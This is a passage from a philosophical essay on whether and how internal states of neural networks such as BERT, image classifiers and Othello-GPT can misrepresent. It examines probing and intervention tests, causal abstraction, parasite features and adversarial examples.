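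The standard for outputs can also change while an earlier state stays the same. Fine-tuning might leave the middle layers almost untouched, with their 70:30 split between "Sydney" and "Canberra", and teach only the last layers to favour "Canberra". Pre-training would still explain the middle state, so on a historical theory its content would still concern text, although the state now helps to produce true answers. A single model may therefore contain states with different standards. Mallory's *Representation in LLMs* recommends allowing for several kinds of vehicle and several formats in one network, and Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components of a system might acquire content through different histories.

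Williams accepts that identifying the task of the whole system does not settle what its states represent. A model whose task is to predict text may or may not rely on a state that corresponds to the real capitals, and fine-tuning for truth only makes such a state more likely. Harding stipulates a task for the network, while Williams wants the training history to determine the task. Both would still have to find out which correspondence the network uses to perform it.

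The candidates may not be limited to capitals and word statistics. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the idea that a network's contents are partly or wholly "alien", meaning that they don't match human concepts, and *Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics* discusses how anyone could recognise such contents. Even a fairly ordinary alternative would change whether the state is accurate. Suppose it represents the city that people most strongly associate with a country. That city is also the capital for France and Japan, but for Australia it is Sydney. The state would then be accurate, and the mistake would be the later layers' use of it to answer a question about capitals.

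## Testing for misrepresentation by changing a network's activations

A network can give a wrong answer because an internal state is false or because later layers use a true state incorrectly. One way to tell these apart is to change the state and see whether the answer improves. Harding sets out the conditions such a change must meet before its result can count as evidence of misrepresentation.

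Her main example uses BERT, a language model from 2018. Researchers train it further on a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a small classifier attached to the last layer converts one of BERT's final activations into a probability that the sentence is grammatical. The system then rejects this sentence:

- John danced waltzes across the room.

Harding imagines a case in which BERT classifies a grammatical English sentence as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb, as in "Mary waltzes well". This would explain the classification, because the sentence would then contain two verbs with nothing to connect them. Harding asks how anyone could check such an explanation.

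### Three criteria for representation

Harding divides the network at the point being studied. The upstream system is the layers that turn the sentence into an activation, and the downstream system is the layers that turn this activation into a verdict. She also specifies a task, which is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. For BERT, the inputs are the labelled sentences, and a good output gives a high probability to the right label.

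On her account, the vehicle is the whole pattern of activations that the inputs of the task produce. One list of numbers is informative only relative to some way of decoding it, much as a single flag on a ship is informative only to someone who has the code. The pattern represents a property, such as part of speech, if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
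- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property for some input.

Philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse conditions like these, and Shea's theory includes versions of them. Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition. The third criterion requires only that error be possible, so one actual case of misrepresentation satisfies it.

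Misrepresenting a property also differs from not representing it. If BERT's activations carried no information about part of speech, BERT might still reject the sentence about the waltzes, but none of its internal states would misrepresent the word's part of speech.

### Probes as stand-ins for the later layers

To test for information, Harding trains a probe on the activations and measures its average loss on new inputs. This loss can never be lower, on average, than the uncertainty about the property that remains for someone who knows the activation. So

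information about the property ≥ uncertainty without the activation − average loss of the probe

Suppose half the words in a test are nouns and half are verbs, which makes the initial uncertainty 0.69 nats. If a probe has an average loss of 0.20 nats, the activations carry at least 0.49 nats of information about part of speech. A high loss would not show that the activations lack this information, because another probe might do better.

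The other two criteria depend on how the downstream system reads the activation, which is harder to determine. Researchers know every multiplication and addition in the later layers, but they can't tell from the arithmetic which properties of the sentence those layers are processing. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers. If a probe can read part of speech from the activation by a simple method, the later layers could plausibly read it in a similar way.

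Harding suggests two constraints on which successful probes are plausible stand-ins, both of which later evidence could overturn. The probe should be linear, because networks often seem to store information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A probe also doesn't qualify if a smaller one of the same kind does at least as well. A large, flexible probe could itself compute the part of speech from information that the later layers never combine.

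Several probes may meet both constraints and give different outputs for the same activation. Harding therefore requires that a change to the activation have the right effect on all of them. Since nobody can train them all, she proposes training several as a sample. She also mentions a method that hides random parts of the activation while the probe is learning, so that a single probe relies on all the places where the network stores the property.

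### Changing the activation for "waltzes"

To test for use, a researcher *ablates* the information, which means making the probes less certain about the property. Harding measures their uncertainty by the entropy of their predictions. If a probe gives "waltzes" a probability of 0.2 of being a noun and 0.8 of being a verb, the entropy is

−0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.8 = 0.50 nats

Moving both probabilities to 0.5 raises the entropy to 0.69 nats, the maximum for two labels. The entropy does not depend on whether the label the probe favours is correct, so truth is irrelevant at this stage.

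The change must also leave other information alone, which Harding calls the control condition. She measures any disturbance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, p and q, for the same labels. To calculate it, one works out

p × ln(p / q)

for each label and adds up the results. The divergence is zero if p and q are identical. For every property other than part of speech, the divergence between a probe's predictions before and after the change should be close to zero.

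The network uses the information if ablating it makes the output worse "in an expected way". Suppose a language model is continuing "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the researcher ablates the information about whether the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50%. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output may score worse on the task, but the ablation has changed the tense, and the model still treats the subject as singular.

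To test for misrepresentation, the researcher *modifies* the activation. The change must reduce the divergence between the probes' predictions and a chosen set of probabilities, and the control condition must still hold. Harding calls the change a *correct* intervention if the chosen probabilities are the true ones. By her definition, an activation misrepresents a property if and only if a correct intervention improves the output in an expected way.

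The word "waltzes" is a noun in the sentence about John, so its true probabilities are 1 for "noun" and 0 for "verb". The divergence is then just −ln of the probability that the probe gives to "noun". With invented numbers, a successful test could look like this:

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's probability that "waltzes" is a noun | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Divergence from the true label | 1.61 nats | 0.11 nats |
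| Another probe's probability that "danced" is a verb | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| BERT's probability that the sentence is grammatical | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The claim that this activation misrepresents "waltzes" holds only if the last number rises. If it stayed at 0.30, BERT's mistake would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps an activation in another layer. The third row, which is the control, changes so little that the divergence is about 0.001 nats. If it had fallen to 0.50, the divergence would be 0.49 nats, and BERT might have accepted the sentence because of the change to "danced".

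A higher probability of "grammatical" is still fairly weak evidence, since BERT has only two possible answers and many unrelated changes could push it towards the right one. A researcher could make the same change to BERT's activations as it processes "John waltzes across the room", where "waltzes" is a verb. Treating "waltzes" as a noun would leave the sentence without a verb, so the probability of "grammatical" should fall. If the probability rose for both sentences, the change probably increased BERT's general tendency to output "grammatical".

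The size of the change also matters. To count as correct, an intervention only has to move the probes' outputs closer to the truth. Raising the probability of "noun" from 0.20 to 0.50 qualifies because it lowers the divergence from 1.61 to 0.69 nats, even though the probe's output then favors neither answer. If BERT improved at that point, this would show that it does better without the false information, but not that it can use the true information instead.

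Harding discusses existing methods that come close to these ideal changes. In one, researchers train a linear probe, remove from the activation whatever that probe reads, train another on what is left, and repeat this until no linear probe succeeds. This approximates ablation, but a non-linear probe may still be able to recover the property. Another method calculates how slightly changing each number in the activation would affect a probe's loss, then adjusts all the numbers in small steps to lower that loss. This approximates a correct intervention. The steps could also alter other information in the activation, so Harding suggests adding a penalty whenever a step changes the predictions of probes for other properties.

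### What the result depends on

Harding deliberately lets the researcher choose the task and the measure of success, to avoid settling whether a language model's states are about the world or only about text. But whether an activation counts as false can depend on that choice. Suppose the task were to predict how hurried readers judge sentences, and most stumbled over "danced waltzes" and rejected the sentence. Correcting the activation would then make BERT's output worse, so by the definition the activation would not misrepresent "waltzes", even though the word is a noun.

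The same thing can happen without a change of task. BERT might again treat "waltzes" as a verb in the ungrammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across room the", but it would be right to reject the sentence. Correcting the part of speech removes one cause of the rejection, so the output may get slightly worse. If it does, the definition implies that BERT has not misrepresented the word, although it has made the same mistake as before. Harding sensibly recommends looking for misrepresentation in cases where the system fails, but the test will then miss errors that do no harm.

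The researcher also has to supply the true label, which is easy for "waltzes" but not for every input. In another of Harding's examples, GPT-3 is given "The doctor told the patient she was unwell. Who was unwell?" and answers that the patient was. When "he" replaces "she", it answers that the doctor was. GPT-3 may be representing the doctor as male. The sentence doesn't specify the doctor's sex, so one could take the true probabilities to be 0.5 each. If a probe then gave "male" a probability of 0.9, the divergence would be 0.51 nats, and the error would be overconfidence. Someone who thought the probability should match the proportion of men among doctors would find a different error, or none.

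Researchers can't control for every other property. Suppose an activation consists of only two numbers, x and y. The probe for nouns reads x, and raising its probability from 0.2 to 0.9 means raising x by about 3.6. If a second probe reads x + y, the researcher can keep its output unchanged by lowering y by 3.6. But if a third probe reads y, the researcher can't keep both outputs unchanged. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room for such adjustments, but they also carry information about many properties, including some that nobody has thought of.

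Harding suggests several partial remedies. Researchers can choose the smallest change that has the desired effect, which should disturb unknown properties less. They can also compare the disturbance with what random changes of the same size produce. If two properties usually occur together, researchers can run the test on inputs where one occurs without the other. If every attempt to change one property also changes the other, she grants that there may be no fact about which of the two the activations represent.

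Another difficulty is the number of layers between the activation and the output. Other parts of the network may compensate for a change to an early layer, leaving the output the same even though the activation was false. A change may also produce an activation unlike any that normally occurs, and later layers may respond to it strangely. Harding suggests applying the network's final step to the result of each later layer to see how the change affects the answer as it develops.

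### Borrowing an activation from another sentence

Many experiments avoid these calculations by replacing the activation with one from another input. For instance, a researcher could take BERT's activation for "waltzes" in "Mary recorded waltzes for the radio" and insert it while BERT processes the sentence about John. If BERT then accepts the sentence, the researcher seems to have corrected the part of speech.

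This works only if BERT represents "waltzes" as a noun in the sentence about Mary. If it makes the same mistake there, the swap replaces one wrong activation with another. When BERT then still rejects the sentence about John, the researcher may wrongly conclude that part of speech played no role. Harding points out that a claim of misrepresentation is about what would have happened if the activation had been right, whereas the swap shows only what happens when the activation is copied from another sentence. BERT handles the sentence about Mary well, which makes it more plausible that the copied activation is right but doesn't guarantee it.

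The borrowed activation may also carry information about recording or the radio. The method is most convincing when the two inputs differ in only one respect, like the two versions of the sentence about the doctor, but such pairs are hard to construct for most properties.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) restates the three criteria for use in interpretability research. Under its third criterion, a property is misrepresentable if a researcher can copy information about it from one input's activation into another's, and so make the network more likely to mistake the second input for one that has the property. This intervention creates an error, whereas Harding's correct intervention removes one that the network has made.

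Creating an error is easier, but it shows only that a false state would mislead the later layers, not that the network ever produces one by itself. Similarly, pushing a fuel gauge's needle to "full" can show that the driver relies on the needle, but not that the gauge ever gives a wrong reading by itself. This version of the third criterion therefore adds little to the criterion of use, because if the later layers use the information in the usual way, wrong information will almost always mislead them.

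### Yetman's map of Toronto

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes a similar set of conditions but drops misrepresentation from the list. A system's internal state represents a feature, he says, if:

- the state carries information about the feature;
- the system is able to exploit this information;
- exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the feature, which means that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour;
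- the state plays a causal role in the mechanisms behind this behaviour.

He holds that the four conditions are together sufficient, and takes no position on whether each is necessary.

Yetman argues against the idea, which he finds in both Shea and Harding, that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure. He imagines finding his way with an accurate map of Toronto. He will reliably arrive if he lines up the map with his compass and follows its directions, but he will reliably get lost if he holds it the wrong way round and follows only half of them. The map is the same both times, so its accuracy cannot by itself explain either result. A driver who uses only the highways will also do just as well with a map that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their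 own, so a test for representation doesn't need to mention misrepresentation.

Harding's paper already contains a good reply. She calls a representation incorrect if it leads the downstream system to treat the input as having a property it lacks when that system interacts with the representation "in the usual way". Holding a map the wrong way round is not the usual way to use it, so the traveller's failure doesn't show that the map is incorrect. Harding also says that an incorrect representation will "typically – though not always" make performance worse. The map with the correct highways is an exception, since the driver never relies on the parts that are wrong. Yetman describes one way of using the map as standard and the other as non-standard, and he needs the notion of an inaccurate map to set up the highway case. His examples therefore suggest that a representation and its use explain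 behaviour together, which Harding can accept.

The usual way of reading a map is less obvious when the map and its reader belong to the same network. Suppose a network's later layers always treat the activations for nouns as if they stood for verbs, and vice versa. Nearly every activation would then be false by Harding's informal account, because that is how the later layers usually read them. But nearly every activation would count as accurate by her probes, which are trained on the true labels, so a correct intervention would have almost nothing to correct. Pushing an activation towards the *wrong* label would improve the output, however, which would reveal the reversal. A complete reversal is unlikely because training adjusts both halves of a network together, and Harding explicitly assumes that the downstream system can handle the information successfully. Her test is thus designed for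 occasional mistakes in a network that mostly gets the property right.

Yetman also argues in a footnote that knowledge cannot be false, yet nobody would conclude that it represents nothing. But someone who knows that it is raining has a belief that would have been false on a dry day. That belief can therefore misrepresent the weather, although it wouldn't then count as knowledge.

He has a better case against tying representations to particular tasks. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, or between any other two points in the city. If researchers say only that BERT represents part of speech *for judging grammar*, they lose this generality. Harding could recover some of it by running the test on several tasks. If correcting the same activation for "waltzes" improved both BERT's judgement of the sentence and its choice of a missing word,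 that would support a single explanation for both mistakes.

Whether a researcher needs the third criterion depends on what they want to explain. Yetman wants to show that language models do more than look up stored responses, which only requires that some of their states carry information and guide robust behaviour. His conditions could establish that BERT represents part of speech without anyone asking whether it ever gets a word's part of speech wrong. But they would not explain why BERT rejected the sentence about the waltzes, and Yetman says he is not offering an account of what determines a state's content.

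### How scientists treat error

Scientists who use the word "representation" don't agree on error either. Baker and colleagues sort scientists' uses of the word into three levels and don't regard any as more correct than the others. At the first level, a representation is any state that carries information. This use provides no way to identify a misrepresentation.

At the second level, a representation must carry useful information in a form the rest of the system could use, and it can be in error relative to what the scientist assumes about the task or the form. For example, one area of the human brain responds strongly to faces. Suppose it responds in exactly the same way to electrical sockets that look like faces. By the first use, the area correctly represents "face or face-like object". But if a scientist assumes that the area's task is to help people recognise each other, its response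 to a socket is an error.

An assumption about the shape of the boundary between categories can have the same effect. Suppose 100 faces and 100 sockets produce patterns of activity that a curved boundary would separate perfectly, but the best straight boundary puts ten on the wrong side. A scientist who assumes that the rest of the brain can only separate patterns with straight boundaries will count ten misrepresentations, while one who allows for curved boundaries will count none. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing at this level determines which assumption to make.

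At the third level, a representation must affect what the system does. Scientists can then start with a particular failure, such as a hand closing on empty air, and look for the internal state that caused the hand to move as if an object were there. Harding's test has this form, but it keeps some assumptions from the second level, because the researcher still chooses the task, the labels and the kind of probe.

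Considering how a state is used also lets us identify misuse, in which a system has the information it needs but acts on it wrongly, as with the prism glasses that flip a person's view. Baker and colleagues count misuse as another kind of misrepresentation. But Harding's reply to the reversed-map case works better if the two are separate, since the map itself is accurate. For the network that gave "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, separating them would also let an engineer know whether to repair the state or the layers that read it.

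### Whether only the whole network represents

All these tests assume that an activation inside a network can have its own content. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that scientists have no good reason to assume this when they treat a trained network as a model of some part of the world. He agrees that the network as a whole represents its subject, because its inputs and outputs stand for measurable things. But he compares it to a highly idealised model, such as one physicists have used to simulate liquid flow by moving points around a grid. The simulation reproduces the large-scale flow, but it would be a mistake to look for something in the liquid that corresponds to each point.

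One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts how much energy it takes to form a material from its elements. Its developers examined the activations and concluded that early layers grouped the elements as chemists do, while later ones dealt with interactions between elements. Duede objects that this interpretation assumes that the layers have such contents. Many patterns in the activations would fit the same predictions, and networks are known to succeed by exploiting accidental regularities. For example, an image classifier may recognise eagles by the blurred backgrounds that are common in wildlife photographs.

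He also considers a stronger view, that every unit and weight helps represent every content, so only the network's entire function represents anything. On this view, BERT as a whole can be wrong about the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", but no smaller state is wrong about "waltzes". Duede notes that a single unit's contribution would then be highly contingent, because retraining the network or changing one weight could alter what every unit does.

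This contingency doesn't show that a unit has no content now. The word "gift" means poison in German and could have meant that in English too, but it still has a definite meaning in English. Harding also doesn't need single units to have contents, because in her account content is carried by patterns across a whole layer, and a linear probe can use every number in an activation at once. Duede also limits his conclusion to the sense in which a scientific model represents its subject. He accepts that activations are representations in the functional sense, in which a state represents something because of its effects on behaviour. Harding tries to make this functional sense precise with her criteria.

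Interventions could provide evidence about the stronger view. If researchers can change how BERT treats "waltzes" while barely affecting its treatment of "danced" and everything else they measure, then at least some information about that word is separable from the rest. If every method that corrected "waltzes" also disrupted BERT's handling of unrelated properties far more than random changes of the same size did, it would be much more reasonable to say that only the network as a whole got the sentence wrong.

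## Choosing between a content with errors and a content without them

Suppose that activations inside a network have their own contents, and that one unit in an image classifier becomes active for nearly every horse and for some cows at night. Interpretability researchers would usually call the unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, the speaker called John suggests that it might instead be a horse detector that is sometimes wrong. This is the disjunction problem again, because the same images activate the unit on either interpretation, so a list of them can't settle which is right.

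One of the dialogue's readers adds a third possibility, that the mistake is in the measurement. Researchers often look for such detectors with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions. If its "cat" direction is also active for raccoons, the classifier may be confusing the two animals. But the autoencoder's training may instead have distorted the direction, in which case the classifier's real cat detector may ignore raccoons.

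### What training favoured

John proposes the teleosemantic approach of asking what training optimised an activation for, as well as what the activation does. He presents this as one way to tackle the problem, not necessarily the right one.

The proposal is easier to apply to a network than to an animal, because researchers can sometimes search the training data. If the data include cows at night labeled "cow", training worked against the unit's response to them but failed to remove it. If some are mislabeled "horse", firing for those cows lowered the loss, as firing for horses did, so the training history partly supports the content "horse or cow at night". If the data include no cows at night, training never acted on the response. One commenter thinks this last case defeats the proposal, since firing for a new cow is as much a by-product of earlier successes as firing for a new horse. A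 teleosemanticist would answer that only horses took part in those successes.

Another commenter doubts that training favours units that each stand for one tidy category. A network could recognise objects perfectly with units for "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", provided it had enough of them in the right arrangement. For example, one unit might fire both for horses and for cows at night, and another only for cows at night. Later layers could subtract the second signal from the first to detect horses alone, and the network would still label every picture correctly.

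Another commenter's remarks suggest a rival description, in which the first unit is an imperfect horse detector and later parts of the network correct its errors. The subtraction and the loss are the same on both descriptions, so we can't choose between them by looking at what training rewarded. It would help to know whether any other part of the network uses the first unit's output without the second's. If one does, and the network then treats a cow as a horse, taking the first unit to represent "horse" explains that failure better than taking it to represent "horse or cow at night".

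### Errors as bad predictions

Another commenter rejects the appeal to training and selection because people can be wrong about things of no particular importance for their survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet. On this commenter's view, a horse-state that fires for a cow is mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a torch would reveal. Someone who confidently expects to see a horse is wrong, but someone who gives equal chances to brown fur and to white-and-black spots may have a state that means "horse or cow at night".

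The proposal gives clear answers at the extremes but not between them. In the earlier example, horses caused 500 of the state's 550 firings. Someone who expects a horse with 91% probability whenever the state fires is making the best forecast the state allows, and it is unclear whether they have made a mistake when the torch shows a cow. Some false beliefs also lead to hardly any bad predictions. Another commenter mentions methyl methacrylate, an adhesive that shops often sell as "plastic epoxy". It isn't an epoxy, but people use it just like one, so a customer who thinks it is one will almost never be surprised.

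A prediction can be bad only if it has a content that the facts don't match, so this account explains one state's content by relying on another's. This is less of a problem when a system predicts its own next input, as in Buckner's example. But if the standard is how well a system predicts its next input, a language model that writes "the earth is flat" may have made no mistake, as Steve observes in the dialogue.

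### A circuit that compares two pairs

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard, makes the choice more precise. Its main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation in the first pair, same or different, is also the relation in the second. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for a diamond and a square with a smiling face and a frowning one. A simple circuit can solve the task:

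- B₁ is 1 if the first two objects are the same, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if the second two objects are the same, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 ("yes") if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and 0 ("no") otherwise.

No part of a neural network is labeled "B₂", so we need an account of what it takes for a network to carry out this procedure. The theory of causal abstraction pairs each variable in the circuit with some part of the network, and requires that intervening on the part have the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the variable. Suppose the network is processing two diamonds and two smiling faces, so B₁, B₂ and C are all 1. A researcher takes the part paired with B₂ and replaces its activation with one from a run in which the faces differed. In the circuit, this amounts to setting B₂ to 0, which changes C to 0. The network's answer should therefore change to "no". If the network and the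 circuit agree under every such intervention, the circuit is a causal abstraction of the network.

The part paired with B₂ need not be a group of neurons. Geiger and other colleagues had earlier trained a network on this task and found no set of neurons that played that role. They found the circuit only after rotating the space of activations, that is, describing each activation by certain weighted sums of the neurons' values.

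Suppose a network matches the circuit on almost every input. To use invented numbers, let each object be one of ten shapes, which gives 100 possible second pairs and 10,000 possible inputs. When the second pair is a circle followed by an oval, the network goes into the state it normally enters for two identical shapes. It then gives the wrong answer for all 100 inputs that end with this pair. A more complicated circuit, with B₂* in place of B₂, would match the network on every input.

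| | Simple circuit | Complicated circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The variable is 1 if the second pair is | the same | the same, or a circle followed by an oval |
| Inputs on which the circuit's answer matches the network's | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| The network's state for a circle followed by an oval | False | True |

According to the theory of Geiger, Harding and Icard, the network strictly implements only the complicated circuit. They hold that an intermediate state gets its content largely from its place in the circuit, so under the complicated circuit, which fits exactly, the state never gets its content wrong by itself. They conclude that such states seem able to misrepresent only if we can prefer a less accurate abstraction to a more accurate one.

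An experimenter could still make the state false under the complicated circuit by overwriting it. This would satisfy Harding's third criterion, but it wouldn't explain the wrong answers the network gives on its own.

### Reasons to prefer the less exact circuit

One possible reason is that the network tends to be corrected. If a larger system treats the network's answer as an error and adjusts the network, the simple circuit describes the ideal the network is moving towards, much as in Buckner's theory. A commenter on the dialogue similarly suggests that a horse detector malfunctions when it fires for a cow if later selection would remove this response, as might happen if a friend pointed out the cow's horns. However, this reason depends on the quality of the corrections. If most of the training examples with a circle and an oval were mislabelled, further training would preserve the network's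 response.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also mention that the simple circuit is simpler, but simplicity alone doesn't show that the network is in error. Specifying one second pair out of 100 takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A researcher needs those bits whether they write the exception into the definition of B₂* or keep B₂ and note that the network gets this pair wrong. The simple circuit is shorter only if the researcher leaves the exception out and accepts that 1% of the predictions will be false.

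Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that good explanations compress what people observe, which seems to favour the simple circuit. They add that compression isn't enough, since a zip file is usually no easier to understand than the original. They also define an explanation's faithfulness by how closely its steps match the network's activations, and the complicated circuit does better by that measure.

Prediction is the reason that Geiger, Harding and Icard develop most fully. Researchers see only a small sample of what a network does, and usually want to know how it will handle new inputs or respond to further training. A child who has really learned to compare shapes and faces by the simple procedure should also be able to compare arrows pointing up or down. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which causal variables, located with linear mappings, helped predict how a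 model would perform on variants of a task.

But prediction doesn't always favour the content with errors. The two circuits make the same predictions about shapes new to both the network and the researcher, because the exception covers only circles and ovals. Suppose the network also confuses squares with slightly rounded squares. Neither circuit would have predicted this, but a third circuit would have. In that circuit, the variable is 1 if the second pair look sufficiently alike, so the state was correct about the circle and the oval, and the mistake was to treat similar shapes as identical. If the exceptions follow no pattern, however, adding them to the content doesn't help predict new cases, and it is more reasonable to call them errors.

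### When any algorithm fits

These comparisons assume that we know which mappings between a circuit and a network to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe another circuit in which one part registers whether the first two objects are the same and another calculates the final answer directly. No part registers whether the second two are the same, but we can work that out from the other two values, so a suitable mapping translates this circuit into the simple one. Setting B₂ then requires changing what a part calculates, not just the value it holds. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the system a variable is represented.

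Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers allow every one-to-one mapping, almost any network implements almost any algorithm. Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs form a countable set, as finite texts do;
- no two inputs produce the same activation in any layer, so every layer preserves all the information about the input;
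- in every layer, some activation would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task, so its answers are the same as the algorithm's.

In outline, an activation that preserves the whole input determines the value of every variable in the algorithm. If each output also has an activation that produces it, the mapping can translate every intervention on the algorithm into an activation that produces the required answer. The mapping can then work like an enormous lookup table that performs much of the algorithm's computation.

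The last assumption excludes the simple circuit, because its answers differ from the flawed network's on 100 inputs. But the theorem would cover the complicated circuit, in which the state correctly represents a wider condition. It would also cover a circuit in which B₂ is 0 for a circle and an oval, correctly representing that they differ, and the final step misuses that state by making an exception for the pair. With unrestricted mappings, interventions would confirm both accounts, so an engineer couldn't use them to find out which part to repair.

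In experiments that went further than the theorem, Sutter and colleagues gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". With flexible non-linear mappings, they matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also matched it to small trained models that couldn't do the task. The success of linear mappings tracked the model's own performance more closely during training.

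Sutter and colleagues compare the mapping in their proof to extreme overfitting. They prove that a mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. When they tested a learned mapping on names that weren't in its training data, it did badly. This supports the reply Geiger, Harding and Icard give in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept that a network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, since each mapping would in principle let someone control the network. But they deny that every such implementation explains much. A mapping that doesn't reflect how the network works gives little guidance about new inputs.

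This is a good reply, but it makes claims about error depend on what researchers want to predict. It also does not specify in advance which mappings to allow. Linear mappings are a natural choice because later layers can probably use linear information easily. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to favour them for the sentences about names, but say they can't formally justify the preference.

### A false match with a linear mapping

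Even linear mappings can find variables that a model doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens with a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. In a simplified version, a number g in an activation is −1 if the subject is "the man" and 1 if it is "the woman", and no later layer reads it. Another number, n, leads to a plural verb if it is positive and a singular verb if it is negative. Both subjects are singular, so suppose n is −0.5 for each.

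A researcher now copies the sum g + n from the sentence about the woman into the sentence about the man, while keeping the difference n − g as it was. The copied sum is 0.5 and the original difference is also 0.5, so

n = (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5

and the verb becomes plural. The experiment makes it look as though the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", although gender normally has no effect on the verb. The paper calls such a variable a parasite feature. Its experiments found one for gender and verb number in the language model Pythia-1b, using mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations.

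They found a more worrying case in Llama 3.1 8B, because researchers had seriously proposed the variable involved, which recorded whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. Copying its value from "18 and 11" to "27 and 64" should change the second answer from 91 to 81, and such interventions often succeeded. But when they removed the variable's two dimensions, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

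Such a variable could produce false evidence of misrepresentation. If the model had answered 81, a researcher could have used these dimensions to "correct" the carry, obtained 91 and concluded that the activation had misrepresented the carry. Harding's criterion of use gives some protection against this mistake, because ablating the dimensions shows that the model hardly depends on them. Sutter and colleagues call this strong evidence rather than proof, since networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

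### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. For example, a network may label a photograph "cat" even though it still looks like a dog to people. This seems to be an error about whether the image shows a cat, but the network may also be responding correctly to a pattern that people ignore.

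In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued for the second view. In one experiment, they altered pictures so that a network would give them new labels, then trained a second network on the altered pictures with those labels. To a person, the training set would have seemed full of mislabelled animals. The second network still learned to classify unaltered pictures, so the alterations must have contained patterns that really do accompany cats, dogs and so on. As *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) explains, networks could learn these patterns even when the visible animal consistently pointed to a different label.

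*Ignition Phase* (2025) summarises the resulting view as attributing a network's vulnerability to its reliance on such patterns, not to encoding errors. But the pattern's presence doesn't determine what the state represents. If the state means "cat", it is false of the altered dog, whereas if it means "pattern that usually accompanies cats", it is true and only the final label is false. Teleosemanticists would presumably disagree about this, as they do about the frog and the pellet. Training kept the state because the label "cat" was correct when the state occurred, and the label was correct because the pattern was present.

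Later work suggests that adversarial images don't all have the same explanation. Judging by its title, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim about useful patterns to medicine. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead points to superposition, in which a network stores many features in overlapping directions, so they can interfere with one another. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes attacks that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights.

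A pattern that another network can learn, and then use to recognise ordinary cats, is a serious candidate for what the state represents. With a blind spot, the only content that would make the state correct may be "image to which these weights respond in this way". That content rules out error by definition and can't be used to predict anything about other images, so the case for saying that the state is wrong is much stronger than it is with a learnable pattern.

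Even where there is a useful pattern, other outputs could provide evidence that a state's content is "cat". A classifier that produces only a label provides little evidence of this kind. But if a model that describes pictures receives the altered picture of a dog and mentions whiskers and retractable claws, some state in the model is leading it to treat the animal as a cat in several ways. The state that detects the pattern might do this directly, or it might correctly represent the pattern and feed a later state that misrepresents the animal. Researchers would have to change the two states separately to tell which.

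## What experiments on trained networks show

Most experiments on trained networks test whether a state carries some information and whether later layers respond to it, but few test whether the state is ever wrong. The board game Othello is useful for studying errors because a researcher can calculate the true position after every move and compare it with the position the network seems to represent.

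### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Each move in its input was a symbol for one of the 60 squares where players can place a disc.

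One version learned from about 140,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The move rated most probable was illegal 5.17% of the time for the championship version and 0.01% of the time for the random-game version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had just memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

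They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. A more flexible probe got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. Training had therefore put information about the board into the activations.

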